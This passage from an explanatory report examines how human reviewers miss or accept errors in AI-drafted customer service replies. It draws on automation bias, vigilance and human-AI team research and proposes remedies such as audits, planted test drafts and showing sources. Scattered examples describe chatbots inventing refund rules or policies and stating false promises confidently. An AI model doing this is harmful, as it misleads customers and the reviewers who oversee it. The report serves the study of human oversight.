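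The timing of this crash doesn't fit the vigilance decrement well, though people sometimes cite it as an example. The operator was distracted throughout the trip, and 19 minutes is shorter than most of the watches in which researchers have measured a decline. Boredom may have led her to pick up the phone. If so, it probably came from many earlier trips on which the car needed little help, and a break after 15 minutes would not have prevented the crash.

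The test car resembles supervised autonomy more than suggestion mode, because it kept moving whether or not the operator looked.

### What carries over to customer service

Most experiments on the vigilance decrement use brief signals, such as a blip or a double step, and anyone who looks away misses them for good. In screening tasks, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A draft in suggestion mode also stays on the screen, so the research on baggage and medical images applies better there. The research on brief signals is more relevant to supervised autonomy, where the bot can send a false promise while the worker is reading something else.

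Neither kind of experiment involves much text. A reviewer can see a gun in a picture of a suitcase, but usually has to open another page to see that a delivery date is wrong. The rarity of errors therefore probably affects service workers earlier in the process, when they decide whether to look anything up for a draft. The threshold model describes that decision quite well, although it wasn't derived from customer service.

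Boredom is probably a smaller problem for service workers today than for drone operators. Alibaba's workers had nearly three chats open at once, and many workers still write most of their own replies. A customer's new message may revive attention, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's experiment. But it also draws attention away from the draft on the screen, and Molloy and Parasuraman found that detection fell over time when people had several tasks.

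Wang and colleagues found that Alibaba workers who supervised a bot switched away from their own chats less often, and spent less time away from them, than workers without one. This was good for the customers in those chats, but it may also mean that workers mostly left the bot alone. They had a financial reason to do so, because their pay depended on both volume and quality for their own chats but on volume for the bot's.

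Time and repetition may also explain fewer missed errors than they seem to. In the Claude Code experiment described earlier, most testers failed to refuse the dangerous command even when it came early in the session, before they could have become very tired or bored.

Boredom could matter more as bots improve. If a bot gets one draft in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer who handles 400 a day will encounter an error about every two and a half days. A company might then ask a few people to do nothing but review, so that other chats don't distract them. Their work would be much more like supervising drones, except that they would get no alert when the bot needed help.

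## Accepting wrong advice from a trusted system

A reviewer can open the right page, find evidence that a draft is wrong, and send it anyway. Suppose the bot drafts a reply promising a customer a full $120 refund for a coat with a split seam. Ben approves it without opening the order, which is complacency. Ana opens the order and sees that the coat arrived 40 days ago, and she knows the refund limit is 30 days. But the draft states, in a friendly and confident tone, that faulty seams qualify for a full refund, so Ana assumes the bot is applying a rule she doesn't know and sends the reply.

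Ana's mistake is an example of automation bias, which means letting an automated system's advice replace one's own judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

Following wrong advice, as Ana did, is a commission error, while missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. For example, the shop's software might flag any draft that exceeds the refund policy. If it fails to flag the coat draft, a reviewer could make an omission error by assuming the draft is fine. Omission errors are hard to separate from complacency, because a reviewer who waits for warnings has mostly stopped looking for problems.

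Ana's reasoning has some merit. Suppose 2% of drafts are wrong, and the order record seems to contradict 80% of the wrong drafts but also 5% of the good ones, because of exceptions she hasn't heard of. Out of 1,000 drafts, the record seems to contradict 16 wrong ones and 49 good ones, so a draft that looks wrong to her is still right about three times out of four. If this one is wrong, the shop overpays by $100, so sending it costs about $25 on average. Asking a colleague would take five minutes and cost about $3 of their time. The bot's good record gave Ana a reason not to overrule it on her own, but it didn't justify skipping the check with a colleague.

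### Students with an imperfect flight computer

According to Aviation Today (2000), a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation with a joystick, pressing one button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map and others when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

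The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave wrong instructions on six. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the average number of correct responses, from which the table is calculated. For the group without the aid, the figure for wrong instructions is the total minus the other two rows.

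| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

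The aid still improved performance overall. With it, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly 20% of events, though people might treat a worse aid differently. The field trials of AI suggestions in customer service could have missed the same pattern, because a gain on ordinary chats can hide a large loss on the few where the bot is wrong.

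When the aid gave an instruction, it was right 94% of the time, but the students put this at about 82% on average. They followed it despite this underestimate, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain their errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

### Failing to look or failing to believe

The students may have seen the gauges and discounted them, as Ana did with the order record, or they may never have looked. Skitka tested this by showing people both pieces of information. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. They then chose which engine to shut down, given various figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

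They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no clear preference when the two were equal. There was also no overall preference for the computer in a similar scenario about a car. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check other sources, not from discounting them. If so, Ben's mistake is common and Ana's is rare, and most of what researchers call automation bias is complacency about advice.

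However, the scenario made the choice unusually easy because it included the reliability of each source, and the computer offered no plausible argument for its answer. Nobody tells a customer service reviewer that the draft is 80% reliable and the order record 90%. The reviewer also has to work out whether the two conflict, since policies have exceptions.

Doctors reading X-rays provide better evidence of discounting, because they have to look at the image to do the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

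Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. They may have looked less closely because they already had an answer, so the study doesn't fully rule out Skitka's explanation. But wrong suggestions greatly reduced their accuracy even though the evidence was on the screen and they were trained to read it. An order record that opens automatically beside each draft would help Ben more than Ana.

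### Calibrated trust and fluent text

In 2004, the human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See described calibrated trust as trust that matches what a system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little ignore help they could use. Trust should also differ between tasks the system does well and tasks it does badly, and change when the system changes.

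Knowing the bot's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to decide which drafts to check. If the shop's bot gets 1% of 800 delivery replies and 15% of 200 refund replies wrong, 38 of the 1,000 drafts contain errors. A reviewer who knows only that the bot is right about 96% of the time, and checks 200 drafts at random, will see about eight of the wrong ones, while a reviewer who checks the 200 refund drafts will see 30.

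Judging a single draft is harder. People often judge a colleague's advice by how sure the colleague sounds. A new worker who is unsure of the refund policy will hesitate, write "I think", or suggest asking someone else. A language model can produce the same polished paragraph whether or not the policy exists. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes the researcher Steven Shaw as saying that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible than that of older automated systems, which gave little more than an alarm or a number.

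It is not clear how much fluency contributes to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A direct test would give reviewers the same wrong drafts in both hesitant and confident wording. The students in the flight simulation followed wrong instructions that contained no persuasive prose, so fluency can't be the whole explanation.

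### Doctors with wrong advice from ChatGPT

In several recent randomised experiments, trained professionals received language model advice that was sometimes wrong. The experiments were in medicine, where a panel can agree on the right answer beforehand.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual resources. One group got unaltered recommendations, and the other got ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

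Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations that included errors scored 73.3%. The first group named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. These averages include the three unaltered cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with errors.

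About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who read them. Because the trial had no group without ChatGPT, it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. The physicians also saw errors in half their cases, far more often than a service worker would, which gave them more chance to become suspicious.

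In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The errors in the advice were GPT-4's own, as they would be in practice, rather than planted by the researchers.

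| Advice from GPT-4 | Accuracy of the advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points, possibly chance |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points, possibly chance |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

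The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. Radiologists were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came first in a list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so the reader stops considering other possibilities, while step-by-step reasoning gives the reader something to check. A service bot that offers three possible replies could have the same effect if all three rely on a refund rule that doesn't exist.

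The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases for each kind of advice. They also include some radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided, because any matching diagnosis counted as following the advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned that way. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong.

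Other evidence on explanations is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. A doctor may find less to dispute in a highlighted patch on an image than in a chain of reasoning. For a refund draft, useful reasoning would state the delivery date, the 30-day limit and where the bot found each. A reason such as "Faulty seams qualify for a full refund" is less useful because it doesn't tell the reviewer where to check the claim.

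### Wrong advice compared with no advice

People can do worse with wrong advice than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. According to the review, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without any advice.

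*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a similar split in a 2023 experiment with management consultants. When the tasks suited the AI's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task just beyond those abilities, they were correct 19 percentage points less often than consultants without it. The two kinds of task didn't look very different to the consultants, so such errors are difficult to avoid just by being careful with hard cases.

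Members of the public seem to follow wrong advice more often than the radiologists did. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could ask an AI assistant that the experimenters had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In one experiment with 359 people, those who used the assistant followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

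People who ask for help probably don't know the answer, so the 79.8% may overstate how often the assistant talked someone out of a correct answer. But the assistant's wrong answers also reduced overall accuracy. In another experiment, some participants got a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice instead of 20%, PsyPost reports, but still accepted more than half of it. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of effort, because many people could see that the advice was wrong once they had a reason to try.

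### How much expertise protects

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, not much better than that of beginners. All three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not have told which group was better at catching errors.

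The AI in that study was simulated, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, which is not typical of a deployed product. But the direction of the result agrees with other research. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify independently. Shaw and Nave found that members of the general public followed the assistant more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on reasoning ability.

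A course on AI does not teach people the subject the AI advises on. The physicians in Pakistan who had completed their AI course still did worse when the recommendations contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. A service worker on a similar course would learn that bots invent policies, but would still need to know the shop's real policy to recognise an invented one.

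New workers gain the most speed from AI suggestions but are probably the least able to reject a bad one. Experience may also protect customer service workers from accepting bad advice less than it protects radiologists. A radiologist sees the same kinds of tumour for decades, but a shop can change its refund policy overnight, and an experienced worker's memory may then be as outdated as the bot's instructions.

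### Rejecting good advice after seeing an error

People can also trust a system too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make forecasting mistakes, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. People were more forgiving of a human forecaster's mistakes.

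A single embarrassing draft could lead a service worker to ignore the bot's later drafts. Suppose a new worker gets 10% of replies wrong alone and the bot gets 5% wrong. The bot drafts a reply congratulating a bereaved customer, and the worker ignores its next 200 drafts. If the worker would otherwise have sent them all unread, ignoring them raises the number of wrong replies from 10 to 20. It also looks diligent, because the worker is writing every reply by hand.

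The medical trials show signs of the same problem. Spitzer's radiologists rejected between 6% and 25% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, depending on the kind of advice. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Doctors who followed all its advice would presumably have scored higher.

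A person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment accepted about half of the better AI's errors and also overruled many of its correct recommendations. Telling such people to trust the AI less would probably make them reject more good recommendations, and telling them to trust it more would make them accept more errors. They needed a better way to tell the AI's errors from its correct recommendations.

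### When people and AI do worse together

A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, because people accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often this happens. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons.

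Vaccaro and colleagues combined them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 1 means one average is one standard deviation above the other.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
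| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text or other content | +0.19, possibly chance |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better one alone. In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the same researchers used bird pictures, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

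Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers are wrong. Review adds errors when reviewers spoil more correct answers than they fix wrong ones, as happened in the hotel study.

The comparison has a demanding baseline because it uses whichever of the human or the AI scored higher, and a company rarely knows in advance whether its workers or its bot are more accurate on a given kind of case. When the two are about equally good, picking the higher score also makes the baseline slightly too high. The analysis relies on the experimenters' scoring, so it doesn't show whether people prevented the few errors that would have done the most harm.

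### Replies and newer results

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers that chose between labels, not language models. The experiments also varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, although having fewer studies also makes a real loss harder to detect.

A more basic criticism is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 tasks and no practice. Only ten told participants whether their answers had been right. Without this feedback, people working with AI tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.17). With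 it, they tended to do slightly better (+0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of 0.31, and explanations with feedback with an uncertain gain of 0.30. Plausibly, people need to find out which explanations were wrong before they can learn to recognise the next wrong one. But no study varied feedback experimentally, and the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say experiments are needed to settle the question. Service workers rarely get such feedback, so for now their situation is closer to that of people in the studies without it.

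*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update restricted to generative AI, is the best test of whether the finding still holds. AI systems searched the literature and extracted the results, with small checks by the researchers. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

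The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers measured the AI by itself. It is larger than the loss in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the experiments, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind today's. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation, not the result of a controlled test.

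Some individual experiments had contrary results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone answered 71% of questions correctly, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested a task closer to a reviewer's job, assessing whether published social science results could be reproduced. People with AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people without it.

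At a service desk, the effect of AI help depends largely on the worker's task. Writing a reply with a bot's help is a creative task, and the 2024 analysis found no loss on such tasks. Choosing whether to send a finished draft is a decision, and combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions. Alibaba's workers were mainly doing creative work because they wrote most of each chat themselves, while a reviewer who clicks through complete drafts all day is making decisions.

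Whether the bot or the reviewer is more accurate can also change from one draft to the next. A current bot may well make fewer mistakes on a routine return than a worker in their first month, and that worker's corrections would then tend to make its drafts worse. But a Cursor employee who had just spoken to an engineer would have known far more about the logouts than Sam, the company's bot.

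## Ways to keep reviewers checking

Urging people to pay attention made no difference in Mackworth's experiments, so the easiest remedy, telling reviewers to be careful, may not work. Other remedies change the job, either by giving reviewers a stronger reason to check or by making errors easier to find. Researchers have tried few of these at a service desk, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, airports and online experiments.

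### Making workers answer for what they approve

Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to look for mistakes first. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) tested this idea in service work with six experiments and 1,370 participants. Participants played an employee in a written scenario and reviewed something an AI system had supposedly written. Some read that they had to verify it thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

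In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts for a clothes shop. One post falsely stated that the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order when the offer covered only orders over $50. In the second experiment, 160 retail workers, a quarter of whom had worked in retail for more than ten years, reviewed a summary of customer feedback that included invented praise for the colours. In both experiments, people who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the false content. Among the retail workers, each extra point on the complacency scale multiplied the odds of accepting the false content by about 1.7. Experienced workers were no less complacent than new ones.

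This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Accountability had a detectable effect on what people accepted only through complacency, which participants reported themselves. Adding this indirect effect to the direct effect gives a total close to zero for the retail workers, though the sum is only approximate in this kind of model. Le and Kunz do not report how many people in each group accepted the false content. Their regressions also appear to use how accountable participants said they felt, not which version of the scenario they read, so the results may reflect conscientious people feeling more accountable and checking more, whatever their manager does.

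A third experiment, about a car dealer's promotional email, distinguished complacency from excessive trust in the AI's expertise. Feeling unaccountable was associated with more complacency but not with more trust. If the same is true in customer service, accountability would help Ben, who doesn't open the order, more than Ana, who opens it but still believes the bot.

The other three experiments looked at working conditions:

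| Scenario | What the AI got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request at an electronics shop | Left out the customer's report of a missing charger | Low accountability clearly went with complacency only when the procedure was detailed and other urgent tasks were waiting |
| Appointments at a clinic | Left out a break the doctor had asked for | Complacent people were less willing to check when they shared the work with a team, but not when they worked alone |
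| Warranty claim for a television | Blamed the customer's power supply for a likely defect | Complacency went with a greater tendency to accept errors when the company judged people on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results |

The clinic result is slightly surprising, because participants in the team version also read that mistakes could disrupt everyone's work. They may have expected a colleague to notice any mistakes. For these three experiments, Le and Kunz analyse attitudes and intentions, not how many people accepted the faulty document. All six experiments used imaginary jobs and managers, so participants didn't have to justify anything to a real manager.

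In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people using an imperfect computer aid made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more, but this correlation doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the extra checking. Pilots, who have licences to lose, may have had much less room to improve than a service worker whose approvals nobody looks at.

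In live chat, the simplest version is an audit in which a supervisor picks eight of a worker's sent replies a day and asks what the worker checked before approving them. At three minutes each, this takes 24 minutes of the supervisor's day and adds no delay for customers. But if one sent reply in a hundred is wrong, the supervisor will find a wrong one only about every 12 working days. Judging workers only on results would therefore mean waiting weeks for an error or relying on complaints, which miss the errors customers believe. If workers are judged on procedure instead, they may check off boxes while errors still slip through, as Kunz and Le describe in an article for managers. A reasonable compromise is for the supervisor to work out the correct reply and ask whether the worker could have found it. Ben would then have to explain himself, and Carla would learn about the courier's page.

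Employees become lazier with human-like AI tools because they feel able to shift accountability to the technology, according to Kropp of the consultancy BCG (Fortune, 2026). To make the tool seem less human, a company can easily label its drafts "draft" instead of giving them a first name.

### Practice with a bot that fails

Workers who have only read that the bot makes mistakes may not act on that warning. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life support system with a computer aid that raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students received a warning that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of ten faults during training.

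In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The first group had learned from one real failure roughly what the second had learned in training, but at a service desk, an error missed that way would reach a customer.

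The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About four in five of those who followed it had not looked up all the readings that could have proved it wrong. The rest had looked at them all and still accepted the diagnosis, much as Ana did with the refund. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern, in which students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for faults the aid missed.

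A service desk would therefore need practice drafts for each kind of error its bot makes, including an invented guarantee, an out-of-date delivery date, a refund to the wrong account and a refusal that leaves out the $20 credit. It could take these from the bot's past mistakes. An hour of practice for 100 workers at $20 an hour costs $2,000, and no customer has to wait. However, the students took their 100-minute test straight after training. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through three months of mostly correct drafts, so a company would probably have to repeat the practice, at least whenever it changes the model or the policy.

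Training of this kind can also make workers trust the bot too little. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing failures affects people more strongly than experiencing a reliable aid. A training session full of absurd drafts might therefore teach workers to ignore the bot. Mixing in good drafts, and telling workers when they have rejected a good one, should reduce this risk.

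### Planting wrong drafts

Airports give screeners practice on the job. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the machine displays a message telling screeners when they have missed one. The planted images make targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect, and they let the airport measure each screener's catch rate.

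Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). The airport planted threat images in 2.9% of bags. About 100 images per screener gave a score of acceptable reliability, meaning at least 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 images on average.

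Scores on planted images also predicted how well screeners found real items. The airport sent people through security with actual prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of the items. The odds of catching one rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. Real items were harder to find than planted ones, so a screener who scores 90% will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. The study shows that planted errors measure detection, but it had no comparison group without them, so it doesn't show whether they improve detection.

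The threshold model from the discussion of rare errors can be used to estimate the possible improvement. Suppose 1% of drafts contain real errors and the company plants enough faulty drafts to raise the share to 4%. If reviewers cannot tell planted drafts from real ones, a reviewer who considers missing an error as bad as stopping a good draft would lower the threshold for stopping drafts. The catch rate for real errors would rise from 10% to 28%, and the number of good drafts stopped would rise to about five per 1,000. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people kept a lower threshold for a while after brief sessions with many targets and full feedback, so it might also help to start each shift with ten minutes of archived drafts, half of them wrong.

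The obvious danger of planting a wrong draft in a live chat is that a customer receives it. The software can prevent this with the following steps:

1. The system holds the bot's real draft back and shows the worker an altered version, with a hidden marker that the worker cannot see.
2. When the worker clicks "send", the messaging system checks for the marker before it transmits anything. If it cannot complete the check, it sends nothing.
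3. Whether the worker approved the draft or stopped it, a message immediately identifies the planted error, so that nobody goes on believing in a refund rule that doesn't exist.
4. The worker then sees the real draft and reviews it from the beginning.

The last step matters because the real draft may also be wrong. Airport screeners had to inspect the bag again after the planted item disappeared, and they could wrongly assume the bag was safe.

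A worker could still retype the false date in their own words or say it to the customer on the telephone, and the marker would be missing. The software would have to disable the refund button while a planted draft is on the screen and block free typing until the worker has dealt with the draft. Each planted draft also makes a customer wait for two reviews. If 3% of drafts are planted, a worker who handles 400 drafts a day would see 12 planted ones. These would take about 12 minutes a day and produce 100 results in a little over eight working days.

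The company can more safely invent the whole conversation, much as some airport systems show a complete prerecorded bag between real ones. No customer is waiting for a reply or can receive a planted error. The company can also include good drafts to measure f, how often workers spoil them, which together with the catch rate decides whether review does more good than harm. Ordinary planted errors measure only the catch rate. However, workers may realise that a customer is fake or remember one from an earlier test. Airport screeners caught more planted images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had just learned the images.

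### Returning to manual work

Reviewers may also check better after doing the bot's job for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the engines over three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the routine failed. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the routine took over again. In the last 40 minutes, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never monitored the engines by hand.

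The spell of manual work helped equally whether it was scheduled in advance or triggered by poor monitoring, so a company could reserve it for workers who miss planted errors. It could also help in a way the simulator study didn't test, because a worker who writes a refund reply from scratch has to open the order and find the policy, as a proper review also requires.

Having workers write without the bot for part of the day reduces output more when the bot normally does more of the writing. At the software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' trial, where the tool raised output by 15%, half an hour a day without it would have reduced output by about 1%. If the bot drafts every reply, and a worker can review one a minute but needs four minutes to write one, the same half hour reduces output by about 5%. New workers may also make more mistakes than the bot during that time. In live chat,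 a company can easily schedule these sessions by switching off drafts at quiet times, but it would have to repeat them, since nobody has shown that the benefit lasts beyond the session.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

A draft influences the person who reads it, so one remedy is to have reviewers decide on their own answer before they see it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to swap in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. An AI system offered suggestions, some of them wrong. In one version, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion. In others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

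These designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. They did not eliminate the problem, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave's 2026 experiments suggest that these people follow wrong advice less often anyway, so the designs may give little help to the workers who are most likely to follow it.

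Asking a service worker for one decision before showing the draft is more practical than asking for a full reply, which would make the draft pointless. Before a refund draft appears, the worker could enter the amount the customer should get. In the coat case, Ana would look at the order and enter $20. When the draft then showed $120, the software could highlight the difference and require a second opinion. She could still decide that the draft was based on a rule she didn't know, but she would have to overrule her own answer. If a fifth of drafts involve refunds and each answer takes 15 seconds, this adds 50 minutes of work per 1,000 drafts, or about $17.

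A compulsory delay before the "send" button becomes active is easier to build but probably less effective in live chat. Laboratory participants have nothing else to do during the wait, but a worker with three chats open will use it to answer another customer. A ten-second "undo" period after the click makes more sense, because workers can take back a hasty approval without having to wait before each reply.

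### Showing doubt and sources

Software can also direct a reviewer to the part of a draft most likely to be wrong, but that part is hard to identify. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so an obvious approach is to highlight the improbable words. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 30 programmers who were using AI code suggestions, and it helped no more than having no highlights. Highlighting the parts that a separate model predicted programmers would edit led to faster work and better targeted changes.

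The distinction matters for customer service because an invented policy is made up of probable words. In "our guarantee covers seams for 90 days", the model might give 60 and 90 similar probabilities, but its probabilities would not show that the guarantee itself might be invented. A company with enough records of workers' corrections could train a model to predict them, but that model would learn mostly about errors workers already notice and could leave others unmarked.

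Showing reviewers sources seems more promising than showing them explanations. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources.

For a refund draft, the screen could show the delivery date from the order record and the relevant policy sentence next to the claim that depends on them. This takes workers no extra time and suits live chat better than any other change to the interface. It also narrows the gap between a check's value to the worker and its value to the company. In the earlier example, a 36-second check was worth the worker's time only when at least 12.5% of drafts were wrong. If the check takes nine seconds because the facts are already on the screen, it is worth the worker's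 time when at least about 3% are wrong.

The software should fetch the delivery date itself, because a model that invents a policy can also cite a real page that doesn't support it, and the link can reassure a reviewer who never opens it. The quality of the sources also depends on the company's records. Cursor's bot had no written device policy to cite, but a blank space where the policy should be would still have been a useful warning.

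### Reviewing only some drafts

A company can also use selective review, in which software sends workers only the drafts that a model marks as doubtful or that could be expensive if wrong, and sends the rest straight to customers. Errors are then more common among the drafts that workers see, and workers have more time for each one.

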